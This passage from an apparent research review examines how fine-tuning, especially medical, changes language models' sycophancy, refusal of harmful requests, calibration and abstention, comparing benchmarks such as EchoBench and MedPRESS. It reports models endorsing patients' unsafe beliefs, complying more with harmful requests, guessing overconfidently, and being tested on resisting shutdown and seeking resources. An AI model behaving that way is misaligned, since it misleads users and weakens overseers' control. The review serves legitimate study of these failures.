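Nghiem and colleagues also ran an experiment relevant to the view that the training examples are to blame. They took 1,000 prompts about extreme sports and fine-tuned each model on either reckless or safety-conscious answers to them, with three seeds for each. The reckless answers produced misalignment rates between 7.4% and 26.4%, while the safe ones produced at most 0.5%. But the safe answers moved Llama's internal state 72% as far as the reckless ones did, and Qwen's 65% as far. Evidently, a model's internal state can change a lot without the model misbehaving, and the content of the answers mattered more than the size of the change. However, these answers encouraged recklessness, and training a model to do something milder, such as never correct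 anyone, might have a much weaker effect.

Harmless data does not fully protect a model either. Mistral crossed the 6% line at nine of 39 checkpoints (saved versions) while training on school maths. Five bad answers out of 72 are enough to cross it, so some of these crossings may be noise.

*Objective Matters* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school maths in several ways and found that training length matters too. After short and medium runs, most changes in traits such as narcissism were too small to distinguish from chance. After longer runs, the models trained with a KL penalty, or with a preference method called ORPO, drifted less than the others. A before-and-after study that uses only short training could therefore miss changes that appear only after longer training. The paper lists TruthfulQA as a test of both sycophancy and truthfulness, but TruthfulQA has no user who states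 a wrong opinion or objects to an answer.

### 213 models from a public library

Developers fine-tune models on a much wider range of data than the few datasets used in laboratory experiments. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) downloaded 213 fine-tuned models from the public library Hugging Face, 121 made from Qwen3-14B and 92 from Gemma3-12B. They gave each of these models and the two originals 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories. Another model scored the replies from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance. The survey measures refusal but not sycophancy, abstention or calibration.

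In many categories, the fine-tuned models complied more on average than the originals. Among the Qwen models, the increase was relatively large for disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud. For requests to infringe copyright, however, both families became safer on average. The spread between models was often larger than the average shift. If shifts follow a bell curve, about one model in six becomes safer even when the spread only equals the average shift, so many individual models probably improved even in categories where the average got worse.

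Many scores hardly changed after fine-tuning. The researchers labelled a shift of less than 0.08 points on the five-point scale "largely unchanged". Their results for a simple guessing rule imply that this was the most common label, and that it applied to 44% to 65% of the combinations of model and category, depending on the test set.

The averages don't isolate the effect of specialist fine-tuning. Fewer than ten of the 213 models have names that point to medicine, law or finance. Seventeen of the Qwen models appear to be successive versions from three reinforcement-learning runs by one group, so they amount to far fewer than 17 independent cases. The names of several others, such as "direct-refusal", suggest that their developers were training for safety, and at least one Gemma model seems to have been trained on deliberately insecure code. This mixture would produce changes in both directions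 even if ordinary specialist data had no effect. The survey is evidence against the claim that fine-tuning always weakens refusal, but it can't separate the effects of forgetting from those of bad examples, because nobody controlled the training data or the length of training.

### Correct advice in a professional field

Kaplan's own experiments come closer to specialist training. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on medical advice, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all, and repeated the test with financial advice. He measured whether the models sought extra resources for themselves, whether they accepted being stopped or changed, and whether they refused harmful requests. Harmful advice changed the models far more than correct advice did. The change was concentrated in particular behaviours, so a single overall score would not have shown it.

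The Qwen model can reason in writing before it answers, and this reasoning hid most of the change. With reasoning on, a version trained on data that was three-quarters harmful behaved like one trained on correct advice alone. With reasoning off, the model's behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share of the training data grew. Researchers comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can therefore miss a change if they test only one setting.

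None of Kaplan's tests included a user who was wrong, but the small sycophancy test by Hu and colleagues points in the same direction. In both studies, correct professional answers did much less harm than bad ones, as we would expect if the examples teach agreement. The results also fit the view that there is little to lose. The best evidence for forgetting comes from SFT on maths and programming, where the average over many behaviours is convincing but the evidence on sycophancy is thin. None of these studies tested whether knowledge of a field makes a model firmer, because none challenged a model on the subject it had just learned.

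## Medical models compared with general ones

Comparisons of released models do challenge medical models on medical questions, but they are less controlled than before-and-after studies, and their results conflict. Most of the medical models gave in more often than a similar general model when the user suggested a wrong diagnosis for a medical image. But Google's medical models gave in less often than their general counterparts when a patient argued over five turns.

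### Two early medical models

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Ensuring Safety and Trust*, tested eleven models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 on each of ten aspects of safety. One aspect was sycophancy, and others included privacy, racial and gender bias, and questions in Chinese and Spanish. Two medical models had the lowest average scores, 0.22 for PMC-LLaMA-13B and 0.29 for Meditron-70B. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.67 and GPT-4 scored 0.71.

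That average is a poor guide to sycophancy, which was one of the three aspects on which the eleven models did best. But the medical models did significantly worse on sycophancy when asked to reason step by step, although this often helps models.

The researchers suggest that medical training may have undone these models' earlier safety training, or that some of them never had any. For models that never had any, the comparison isn't evidence about specialist fine-tuning, because there was no safety training to undo. Llama 3 is also from a newer generation than the Llama models that the two medical models were built on.

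### A wrong suggestion about a medical image

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *EchoBench*, tested whether 24 models that accept images as well as text would defer to a user's claim. Each of the 2,122 multiple-choice questions asks for a diagnosis from an image, such as an X-ray. The researchers asked every question without a hint, then again with a message favouring a wrong option. The 90 messages, ten for each of nine kinds of bias, included ones from a patient who had read something online, a student quoting a professor, and a physician relying on long experience. The researchers kept only wordings that had swayed models in early trials, so the rates of deference are probably higher than in ordinary conversation.

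| Model | Type | Right without a hint | Gave the suggested wrong answer | Changed its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med v1.5 | Medical | 32.75% | 98.75% | 70.71% |
| Qilin-Med-VL-Chat | Medical | 29.78% | 97.71% | 68.62% |
| RadFM | Medical | 23.81% | 77.15% | 58.08% |
| MedDr | Medical | 52.45% | 58.48% | 58.32% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | General | 43.45% | 55.39% | 42.77% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | General | 48.12% | 38.51% | 26.08% |
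| InternVL2.5-8B | General | 55.47% | 81.72% | 67.03% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | General | 28.89% | 95.17% | 71.44% |

LLaVA-Med's rate is 43 points higher than LLaVA's, but the scoring accounts for part of the gap. Yuan and colleagues count every question, including those the model got wrong without a hint, and sometimes the user suggested the answer the model had already chosen. The last two columns imply that such cases make up at least 28 points of LLaVA-Med's rate and at least 12.6 points of LLaVA's.

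Even so, LLaVA-Med must have abandoned at least 96% of the answers it originally had right, because it departed from the suggested answer on only 1.25% of questions. The published figures don't allow a similar estimate for LLaVA. It departed from the suggestion on 44.61% of questions, slightly more than it had first answered correctly, so it could have kept all its right answers.

The two models compared here may also differ in more than medical training. Yuan and colleagues say only that LLaVA-Med was fine-tuned from the LLaVA series, which includes models built on different language models, and they don't establish that these two share one. If the underlying language models differ, the gap also reflects differences that existed before any medical training.

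The researchers blame poor medical data, which they think left the worst medical models unable to follow instructions. This raises another problem, because the test can't distinguish a model that defers to the user from one that is swayed by any option the prompt names, as models partly were in Yao and colleagues' tests. A prompt that names a wrong option and says the user doubts it would be a useful control. Indirect evidence suggests that instructions have little effect on LLaVA-Med. Showing the models one example of blind agreement and one of independent reasoning lowered GPT-4.1's rate by 25.4 points and LLaVA-Med's by only 2.6. But LLaVA's rate fell by only 3.7 points, so medical training may not be the reason.

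MedDr gave the suggested answer about as often as LLaVA and was more accurate, but it changed its answers more often. The study includes no matched general model for MedDr, so it can't show whether medical training made MedDr more or less likely to defer. General open models ranged from 38.51% to 95.17%, nearly as wide a range as that of all the models tested. DeepSeek-V3, which was released as a text model, had the highest figure. Its low accuracy suggests that it was mostly guessing, and a model that can't interpret the image has little basis for contradicting a physician.

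Yuan and colleagues also found that models gave in less often in the medical departments where they were more accurate, and they conclude that knowledge protects a model from pressure. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a more accurate model is less likely to have already chosen the wrong answer that the user then suggests. The measured rate of giving in would therefore fall even if knowledge gave no protection.

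### Five turns with an insistent patient

MedPRESS, the benchmark by Joy and Farhan, consists of 600 scripted conversations on 60 topics where public health advice is clear, such as whether to seek emergency care for a possible stroke. A physician checked the safe position in every case. The user starts with a question that contains an unsafe belief, then appeals to personal experience, friends' opinions and material found online, and finally demands agreement. The first turn therefore tests deference to a claim, and the later turns mostly test capitulation.

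The researchers ran each conversation under four versions of the instructions, which gave 12,000 replies per model. Another model, Qwen3-32B, classified each reply as safe, agreeing with the unsafe belief, or ambiguous. The 20 models tested included Google's general Gemma 3 and medical MedGemma, each in the same two sizes.

| Model | Unsafe agreement | Safe | Ambiguous | Conversations with any unsafe agreement |
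|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 67.9% | 16.4% | 15.7% | 99.9% |
| MedGemma 4B | 46.2% | 20.2% | 33.6% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.4% | 24.4% | 14.1% | 97.0% |
| MedGemma 27B | 47.6% | 32.2% | 20.1% | 87.9% |

Unsafe agreement is clearly lower in both medical models, but safe replies, in which the model corrects the patient, rose by less because ambiguous replies also increased. In the 4B pair, unsafe agreement fell by 21.7 percentage points, while safe replies rose by 3.8 and ambiguous ones by 17.9. Safe replies rose more in the 27B pair, by 7.8 points, while ambiguous ones rose by 6.0 and unsafe agreement fell by 13.8.

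The small model did worst when the patient resisted seeking care for worrying symptoms, which is where caution matters most. Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B both gave safe replies 14.1% of the time. Unsafe agreement fell from 71.7% with Gemma to 54.1% with MedGemma, but ambiguous replies rose by the same amount. The judge's notes describe most of MedGemma's ambiguous replies as vague, noncommittal or failing to reject the belief, and a patient may well take such a reply as permission not to seek care.

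Still, an evasive reply is less harmful than an endorsement, and evasion explains only part of the improvement. Among replies that took a clear side, 30% of MedGemma's were safe at 4B, compared with 19% of Gemma's, and 40% compared with 28% at 27B. MedGemma also took longer on average to reach its first unsafe agreement in all 24 comparisons, which matched the models on size, type of conversation and instructions. The choice of cases can't explain gaps this large, although the judge's accuracy is less certain. Two people largely agreed with its verdicts on 100 conversations, but all 100 came from MedGemma 27B, and nobody made the same check for Gemma.

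Several general models did better than both MedGemma models. Llama-3.2-3B, which is smaller than both, agreed unsafely in 42.8% of replies, Llama-3.3-70B in 34.7%, and GPT-5.4-Mini in 21.9%. GPT-5.4-Mini gave safe replies 74.7% of the time.

### Exam questions with a second opinion

A third test also includes MedGemma but has no Gemma 3 model to compare it with. In *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025) used 1,273 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. They suggested a wrong option either in the question, using wordings from an earlier benchmark, or after the model had answered, in messages that attributed it to sources such as a senior clinician, colleagues or a recent similar case. The table gives each model's starting accuracy and the average relative change in accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 60% would count as −25%.

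| Model | Starting accuracy | Suggestion in the question | Suggestion after the answer | Neutral request to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 64.2% | −17.3% | −15.5% | −0.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 84.7% | −6.9% | −18.3% | −0.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.5% | −1.0% | −3.8% | −0.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5% | −0.4% | −3.2% | −0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2% | −2.1% | −46.7% | −7.2% |

The neutral requests barely affected MedGemma, so random answer changes can't explain much of its losses. Both MedGemma models gave in more than the two GPT models, but after answering, they gave in much less than Claude Sonnet 4. The general models differ from one another more than the medical models differ from GPT-4.1, so the test can't show what medical training contributed.

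The two MedGemma models offer a rough test of the effect of knowledge. The larger one had more knowledge and lost less accuracy when the suggestion was in the question, but it lost slightly more when the suggestion came later. This would fit Yao and colleagues' finding that a firm answer protects against a claim in the question better than against one made afterwards. However, the larger model's greater loss from later suggestions depends on a single message, which said that an automated system expected a particular option. That message cut MedGemma 27B's accuracy from 84.7% to 40.1%, perhaps because the model treated it as stating what the task required. Over the other four messages, the 27B model lost 9.8% on average and the 4B model lost 17.0%.

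Manczak and colleagues also tested replies that gave the model several sentences of clinical information instead of an opinion. When a passage supported a wrong option without stating anything false, all five models lost between a third and a half of their accuracy on average, and the MedGemma models did no worse than the rest. This is weaker evidence of sycophancy, because a model that changes its answer in response to misleading evidence isn't necessarily accommodating the user.

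### How Google trained MedGemma

According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), Google built the 4B MedGemma model from the pretrained version of Gemma 3, which had no chat training. Google continued the pretraining with Gemma 3's original mixture of text and images, and gave new medical images a weight of 10%. It added no medical text at this stage.

Chat training came next and followed Gemma 3's recipe, with medical material added to both steps. The first step was distillation, in which a model learns to match the probabilities that a larger model assigns to each next token. Google had a large chat model answer about 200,000 medical questions from exams and other collections, plus another 200,000 that it made up. The second step was reinforcement learning, which included medical images with their accompanying text. The description of this step lists no preference data. The shared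 recipe implies that MedGemma kept Gemma 3's general preference training, but we can't tell from it how much of that training rewarded disagreement.

The text-only 27B model received only the chat training, without the image training. Manczak and colleagues used the 27B version that also accepts images, which started from the pretrained Gemma 3 27B, according to Google's *MedGemma model card*. Both sizes of MedGemma were therefore developed more alongside the Gemma 3 chat model than from it. The comparison shows what happens when a developer includes medicine in a model's chat training, but not what happens when a hospital fine-tunes the finished chat model on its own records.

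This recipe is unlikely to cause forgetting of the general chat training, because that training happened alongside the medical training rather than before it. The medical answers also came from a chat model, so they probably resembled a general model's answers more than an exam's answer key does. This resemblance should matter if the examples teach models to agree with users.

Google doesn't seem to have aimed to make MedGemma firm when users object. The *MedGemma 1 model card* lists safety tests for child safety, harmful content, stereotyping and medical harms, but none for this. InfoQ (2025) noted at the release that Google had not evaluated the models for multi-turn conversations, which MedPRESS measures. The technical report found only minor losses on three general tests, but those tests cover knowledge and reasoning.

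### Recipe, knowledge or age

Newer general models don't consistently give way less than older ones, so age may not explain why some medical models did badly, though most of those are older than MedGemma. In EchoBench, mPLUG-Owl3 gave the suggested wrong answer 87.73% of the time, compared with 63.88% for its predecessor, and InternVL2.5 was also worse than InternVL2. Google's Gemini Flash, however, improved from one version to the next. In MedPRESS, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, agreed unsafely in 66.1% of replies, far more often than the small Llama model from 2024.

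Medical knowledge helps explain how often the models replied safely, but not the main result, which is how often they agreed with unsafe beliefs. The *MedGemma Technical Report* gives the four Google models' accuracy on MedQA, the collection of licensing exam questions that Manczak and colleagues used, as 50.7% for Gemma 3 4B, 64.4% for MedGemma 4B, 74.9% for Gemma 3 27B and 87.7% for the text-only MedGemma 27B. Their shares of safe replies in MedPRESS rise in the same order, from 16.4% to 20.2%, 24.4% and 32.2%. Unsafe agreement doesn't follow that order. Gemma 3 27B scored higher on MedQA than MedGemma 4B, yet it endorsed unsafe beliefs in 61.4% of replies, compared with 46.2% for MedGemma 4B.

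In this family, models with better knowledge corrected users outright more often, while something else in the medical training made the models less likely to endorse a false belief. Four models are too few to establish this, and the pattern does not hold when other families are included. Missing knowledge is unlikely to explain most failures, because 84.3% of first replies across all 20 models were safe, and the models generally gave the right advice before abandoning it.

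That leaves the training recipe as the best explanation for the conflict. According to Yuan and colleagues, LLaVA-Med learned from medical data poor enough to damage its ability to follow instructions. MedGemma learned from both general and medical data, with answers from a capable chat model. Part of its training was reinforcement learning, which changed models less than SFT did in Elcock and colleagues' study. But the two models also took very different tests: one had to choose a letter after looking at an image, and the other had to keep advising a patient in its own words. Nobody has yet given both models the same test, so some of the conflict could come from the difference in tests.

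MedGemma 4B accepts images, so researchers could run EchoBench on both it and the Gemma 3 4B chat model. They could then fine-tune that chat model on MedGemma's medical questions with ordinary SFT and test the result. If the fine-tuned model gave in to users more often than Gemma 3 did, and MedGemma gave in less often, the difference would come from the training method, since all three models would share the same pretrained starting point and much of the same medical material.

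Testing MedGemma 1.5 on MedPRESS would help to clarify the role of knowledge. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 4B model that has the same architecture as its predecessor and broadly the same training recipe, but scores 69.1% on MedQA, up from 64.4%. If knowledge leads models to correct patients outright, the newer model should give slightly more safe replies. The test would be imperfect, because Google also added specialist teacher models and synthetic user questions about health, either of which could change how the model treats a patient who disagrees.

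## What happens to calibration and to admitting ignorance

The comparisons of medical and general models so far cover the models' answers but not their confidence. A specialist model can hold its position against a mistaken patient and still mislead people if it presents guesses as confidently as facts.

General chat models are already overconfident, so a specialist model's overconfidence may not come from its specialist training. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), chat training raised the accuracy of six base models by an average of 3.7 percentage points but raised their calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in the usual chat format added another 2.7 points. General models that accept images are also overconfident about medicine. Every model in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) was more confident about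 medical images than its accuracy justified, and larger models were no better. The relevant comparison is therefore between a specialist model and the general model it came from.

### A medical Llama and its general counterpart

Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on medical text. Both tests used terms from patients' records. In one, the models had to pick the right definition out of five, and in the other, they had to judge whether a term was jargon that a layperson probably wouldn't understand. Keng and Sun measured each model's confidence by the probabilities it gave the answer letters.

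UltraMedical was overconfident on both tests, mainly when its confidence was high. The general model's confidence stayed closer to its accuracy. UltraMedical also scored lower, with 53.1% against 58.8% on jargon and 74.1% against 76.1% on definitions, though the difference on definitions could be chance.

On the jargon questions, UltraMedical was wrong on 368 that the general model got right, and in 367 of them it had called an ordinary word, such as "tablet", jargon. Its preference for the wrong answer in these cases averaged 3.04 in log-odds, or about 95% confidence. The general model was wrong on 197 questions that UltraMedical got right, with an average of 1.64, or about 84%. A model that favours one answer this strongly will look overconfident on any test where that answer is wrong half the time, so part of the gap may have little to do with medicine. The definitions test is stronger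 evidence, because the right answer was equally likely to be any of the five letters.

Keng and Sun don't conclude that medical content caused the overconfidence, because the two models also differ in how their developers trained them. They tried to fine-tune a controlled version, but it was too unreliable to use.

### Image models from different families

In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four models 1,179 questions about medical images and had them state their confidence. The last column of the table shows how well that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, where 50% is no better than chance.

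| Model | Type | Calibration error (ECE) | Separation of right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-med-7B | Medical | 44.28% | 49.48% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | General | 32.70% | 56.35% |
| Molmo-7B | General | 27.68% | 51.92% |
| MedVLM-R1 | Medical | 25.62% | 49.64% |

Du and colleagues compare LLaVA-Med with Molmo and suggest that SFT on specialist data may harm calibration. But these models come from different developers, so the difference may have nothing to do with medical training. LLaVA-NeXT is a closer comparison because it and the LLaVA-Med version tested both use a Mistral language model. LLaVA-Med's calibration error is 16.6 points higher than Molmo's and 11.6 points higher than LLaVA-NeXT's, and some of the latter gap may exist because LLaVA-NeXT is a newer design. MedVLM-R1 had the lowest error of the four, so medical training doesn't always worsen calibration. It was trained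 with reinforcement learning, which is consistent with SFT harming calibration, but it too started from a different model.

The models' confidence hardly distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones, which makes expected calibration error (ECE) harder to interpret. If two models both give every answer 90% confidence, but one is right 60% of the time and the other 45%, their ECEs are 30% and 45% even though their confidence is identical. LLaVA-Med's higher ECE could therefore come from lower accuracy rather than higher confidence.

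*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) compared general and medical models within the same model families, 16 models in all, and found overconfidence in both groups. Medical training did not consistently make answers more or less stable when the researchers reworded a question.

Reinforcement learning does not guarantee useful confidence either. In *Separating Capability from Confidence*, Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-2B and MedGemma 1.5 4B on questions about medical images, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). After training, the models' stated confidence was only weakly related to whether their answers were right. Small classifiers using the models' internal states predicted correctness much better, so the models contained information about their own reliability that their stated confidence did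 not reflect.

### One model, twelve measures of confidence

Testing the same model before and after fine-tuning avoids mismatched model families. In *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), researchers fine-tuned six models on translation, reading comprehension or school maths and scored their confidence in 12 ways, giving 216 combinations of model, task and score. Some scores use the probabilities of the words in an answer, and others measure how much the answer varies over repeated attempts.

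To judge each score, the researchers discarded the least confident answers first and tracked the average quality of the rest. If $A$ is the area under the resulting curve, the prediction-rejection ratio is

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{confidence}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

where "random" means discarding answers at random and "best" means discarding the worst answers first. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 means that the confidence score is useless for sorting answers.

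After fine-tuning, the ratio was worse in 112 combinations (a statistically clear change in 43) and better in 104 (statistically clear in 47). It also varied with the number of epochs (passes through the data), falling by up to 0.29 from one epoch to the next. The researchers conclude that nobody can predict from the original model whether the ratio will improve or worsen.

This even split may come from a scoring error. High word probability indicates confidence, while high entropy, meaning that the model spreads its probability over many words, indicates doubt. A fair comparison must therefore reverse the entropy scores, and the published figures suggest that the researchers didn't. For BART, a small language model, on reading comprehension, the ratio rose by 0.626 with word probability and fell by 0.638 with entropy. Opposite changes of similar size appear across most models and tasks.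 If the entropy scores weren't reversed, roughly half of the 216 results would be declines whatever fine-tuning did. The same error could explain the paper's finding that scores based on repeated attempts tend to become underconfident.

Measured by word probability alone, which needs no reversal, sorting improved after fine-tuning in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task. Four of the five declines were in maths. Even this result may overstate the benefit of fine-tuning, because some of the models could not do the task properly beforehand.

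A model can get better at sorting its answers and still be overconfident. If its confidence rises from 60% to 90% in its weaker answers and from 80% to 99% in its stronger ones, the order stays the same and so does the ratio. Word probabilities tended to rise during training whether or not the answers improved. For Llama 3.1 on reading comprehension, between the first epoch and the end of training, confidence rose while quality fell in 51% of answers, and the opposite happened in 12%.

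### New facts and the habit of guessing

Two explanations for such changes seem to conflict. One attributes them to facts in the training data that are new to the model, and the other to facts the model had already learned.

Gekhman and colleagues reported in 2024 that models fine-tuned on new facts began to miss questions they had previously answered correctly. A common explanation is that each training example supplies an answer the model had no basis for giving, so the model learns to produce plausible answers whether or not it has the knowledge.

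Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment. They counted a fact as known if the model always answered correctly under varied prompts, and as unknown if it never did. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts of each kind. Its accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% as it learned the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown ones. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed near 96%.

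Kaplan and colleagues doubt that guessing explains the fall. In a further test, they taught the model the countries of invented places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with random codes. After 10,000 such facts, accuracy on real places dropped by 10.3 points with the realistic names and 2.1 points with the codes. After a million, the drops were 39 points with the realistic names and at most 4 with the codes. The model had received equally many unfamiliar answers in both cases, so a habit of guessing should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts. They conclude that new facts interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way. Many drug names also resemble one another, so medical data might be especially prone to this interference, but the experiment did not include any.

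Penalizing the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself cut the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, which supports forgetting as the explanation. But the model originally knew the answer to every test question, and a model that has learned to guess can still answer such questions correctly. The experiment therefore shows that guessing isn't needed to explain the lost facts, but it doesn't show that the model still admits ignorance when it doesn't know an answer.

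Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested abstention directly. They split the answers in a public collection of conversations into single claims and checked which claims the base model Qwen3-4B could recall. They then fine-tuned the model on versions of the answers with different shares of known claims. Every version contained the same prompts and the same 302 examples of abstention. They asked each model for 500 short biographies and descriptions of 500 other subjects.

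| Known claims in training | Abstentions, biographies | Claims supported, biographies | Abstentions, other subjects | Claims supported, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 97 | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 45 | 78.7% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 22 | 79.0% |

This is good evidence for the guessing account. When half the claims were unknown, the model almost stopped abstaining on biographies, despite having seen just as many examples of abstention. The training answers also unavoidably became shorter as the share of known claims fell, but length alone seems unlikely to have such a large effect.

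Training a model only on claims it already knows can make it decline more questions that have answers. Becker and colleagues compared ordinary SFT with their full method, which removes unknown claims and adds abstentions where too little remains. Their closest test of deference to a claim used questions with a false premise. The model declined 64.1% of these with the full method, up from 56.6% with ordinary SFT. The published scores imply that it also declined about 23% of comparable answerable questions, up from 12%. On questions about invented things, it recognised 79.1% as unanswerable, up from 50.7%, but wrongly declined nearly half of the answerable ones.

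These models started as base models, so the study doesn't show what happens when a developer fine-tunes a finished chat model. The public versions of OLMo 3 7B give some idea of how much abstention such fine-tuning could undo. The model abstained on 9 of the 500 biographies after SFT, 200 after DPO and 229 after RLVR. Specialist SFT would come after the stages in which the model learned to abstain.

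### Familiar facts and rising confidence

In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) instead attribute poor calibration to training on facts the model already knows. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on equal-sized sets of science questions, varying the share of already known material from none to all. The larger that share, the worse the model's calibration became. They found the same pattern with other models and with medical exam questions.

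SFT keeps raising the probability of the supplied answer, so the model's confidence continues to rise after it has learned to choose correctly. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with known facts, accuracy on new questions levelled off after about 200 steps, but confidence kept climbing and by step 600 averaged above 85% even for wrong answers. With unknown facts, accuracy and confidence rose together.

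Deleting known examples does not reliably help, since removing a quarter of them improved calibration on one dataset and worsened it on another. Wang and colleagues' method, CogCalib, keeps the known examples but discourages extreme confidence in them. One version reduced calibration error on the science questions from 11.2% to 2.5% and slightly raised accuracy. In a model trained on medical exam questions, calibration error on separate health questions fell from 16.5% to 8.8%.

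### How both can be true

These studies measure different failures. Becker and colleagues count how often a model answers when it should abstain. Wang and colleagues mainly use multiple-choice tests, in which the model always answers, and measure how much confidence it assigns to its choice.

In a hypothetical example, a model gets 100 questions, 60 on familiar topics and 40 on obscure ones. It answers all the familiar questions with 90% confidence and gets 54 right. It abstains on 30 obscure questions and answers the other ten with 20% confidence, getting two right. Suppose training on familiar facts raises its confidence to 99% on familiar questions and 60% on obscure ones, without changing any answers. Suppose instead that training on new facts leaves its confidence unchanged but stops it from abstaining.

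| | Before | After familiar facts | After new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstentions | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Right answers | 56 | 56 | 62 |
| Wrong answers | 14 | 14 | 38 |
| Accuracy when it answers | 80% | 80% | 62% |
| Average confidence | 80% | 93% | 62% |
| Calibration error | 0% | 13% | 0% |

Fine-tuning on familiar facts badly harms the model's calibration but adds no wrong answers. Fine-tuning on new facts adds 24 wrong answers, yet the model stays perfectly calibrated because it gives its guesses with suitably low confidence. Detecting both kinds of damage therefore requires testing calibration and counting wrong answers.

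Real specialist data contains both kinds of fact, so a medical model could learn both to guess and to be nearly certain of its guesses. The division isn't exact, since Prashant and colleagues' models had worse Brier scores after training on invented authors, whose details were new to the models.

### Recalibration after each update

A developer can also leave the fine-tuned model alone and correct its confidence afterwards. One method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores $z_k$ by a number $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

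$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 lowers the model's confidence without changing which answer ranks first, but a value that suits one kind of question may not suit another. When Wang and colleagues chose $T$ using the medical questions from fine-tuning, calibration error rose from 16.5% to 36.8% on separate health questions and from 22.6% to 34.2% on law questions. The fine-tuning questions required written answers and the others were multiple-choice, so the change of format may have contributed more to the increase than the change of subject. When the fine-tuning questions were also multiple-choice, adjusting $T$ reduced calibration error slightly on all the other tests.

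Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, propose a separate correction for each task, renewed after every update. They use conformal prediction, in which the model gives a set of possible answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Each answer $y$ to a question $x$ gets a score $s = -\log p(y \mid x)$, and the set includes every answer whose score is at most a threshold $q$. To choose $q$, the developer takes $m$ questions with known answers, sorts the scores of the right answers from lowest to highest, and picks the one in position

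$$\lceil (m+1) \times 0.9 \rceil$$

With 200 questions, that is the 181st. If its score is 1.61, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 20%.

Fine-tuning changes the probabilities, so the old threshold no longer fits. Shihab and colleagues fine-tuned five models on sequences of tasks and then retested them on the tasks they had already learned. When Llama-3 8B moved from general questions to medical ones, its sets contained the right answer 22 percentage points less often, while its accuracy fell by only 3 points. For legal questions, the losses were 27 and 4 points. (One of their most striking examples is weaker than it looks. A small model's sets failed badly on a three-way language test while its accuracy barely changed, but that accuracy was only 30% to begin with, about the level of guessing.)

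Their remedy, calibration replay, is to set aside 200 labelled questions per task, keep them out of training, and use them to recompute each threshold after every update. Across the five models, this reduced the average loss of coverage from 19.0 to 1.2 points in the medical sequence and from 22.8 to 1.6 in the legal one. In their hardest sequence, one threshold shared by all tasks left a loss of 5.6 points, compared with 1.8 for separate thresholds.

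The repair changes only the sets, so the model makes the same mistakes as before and does not regain facts it lost in fine-tuning. If the model has become less certain, the new threshold may let in more answers. A set that lists all four options always contains the right one but is no use to the user. Shihab and colleagues report how often the sets contained the right answer, but not how large they became. The method also needs labelled examples for every task, and its guarantee covers only questions with a fixed list of possible answers, which excludes most medical or legal advice.

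A new threshold also doesn't change how confident the model sounds in conversation. To change that, a developer can fine-tune the model on examples that teach it to state its confidence accurately. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), this kind of fine-tuning improved GPT-4.1-mini's calibration on new questions from the same field, with some benefit for medical and legal questions outside its training.

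A threshold chosen on neutral questions may also fail when users push back. If a user names a wrong answer and the model gives it more probability, the right answer can drop out of the set. A developer could include such exchanges among the 200 labelled questions. This would make the sets more reliable when users suggest wrong answers, but it wouldn't make the model more willing to contradict them.

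## Whether the behaviour is erased or only no longer expressed

The nutrition models described earlier stopped acknowledging that a request had nothing to do with food. Their replies alone can't show whether training erased the distinction between meals and everything else, or whether the models still made that distinction internally and produced an estimate anyway.

If training has erased the model's distinction between questions it should answer and questions it should decline, the developer has to teach it again, probably with many examples on many topics. If the distinction survives but influences the replies less, a few examples or a small change to the weights may be enough. In that case, a monitor that reads the model's internal states could also identify the questions it should decline.

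Researchers look for a surviving distinction with a linear probe. As a model reads a prompt, every layer produces a list of numbers $h$ at each token, several thousand numbers long in the models discussed here. The probe turns that list into a single score:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Researchers choose $w$ and $b$ so that $p$ is close to 1 for one kind of prompt, such as unanswerable questions, and close to 0 for another, such as answerable ones. They often report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen unanswerable question scores higher than a randomly chosen answerable one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

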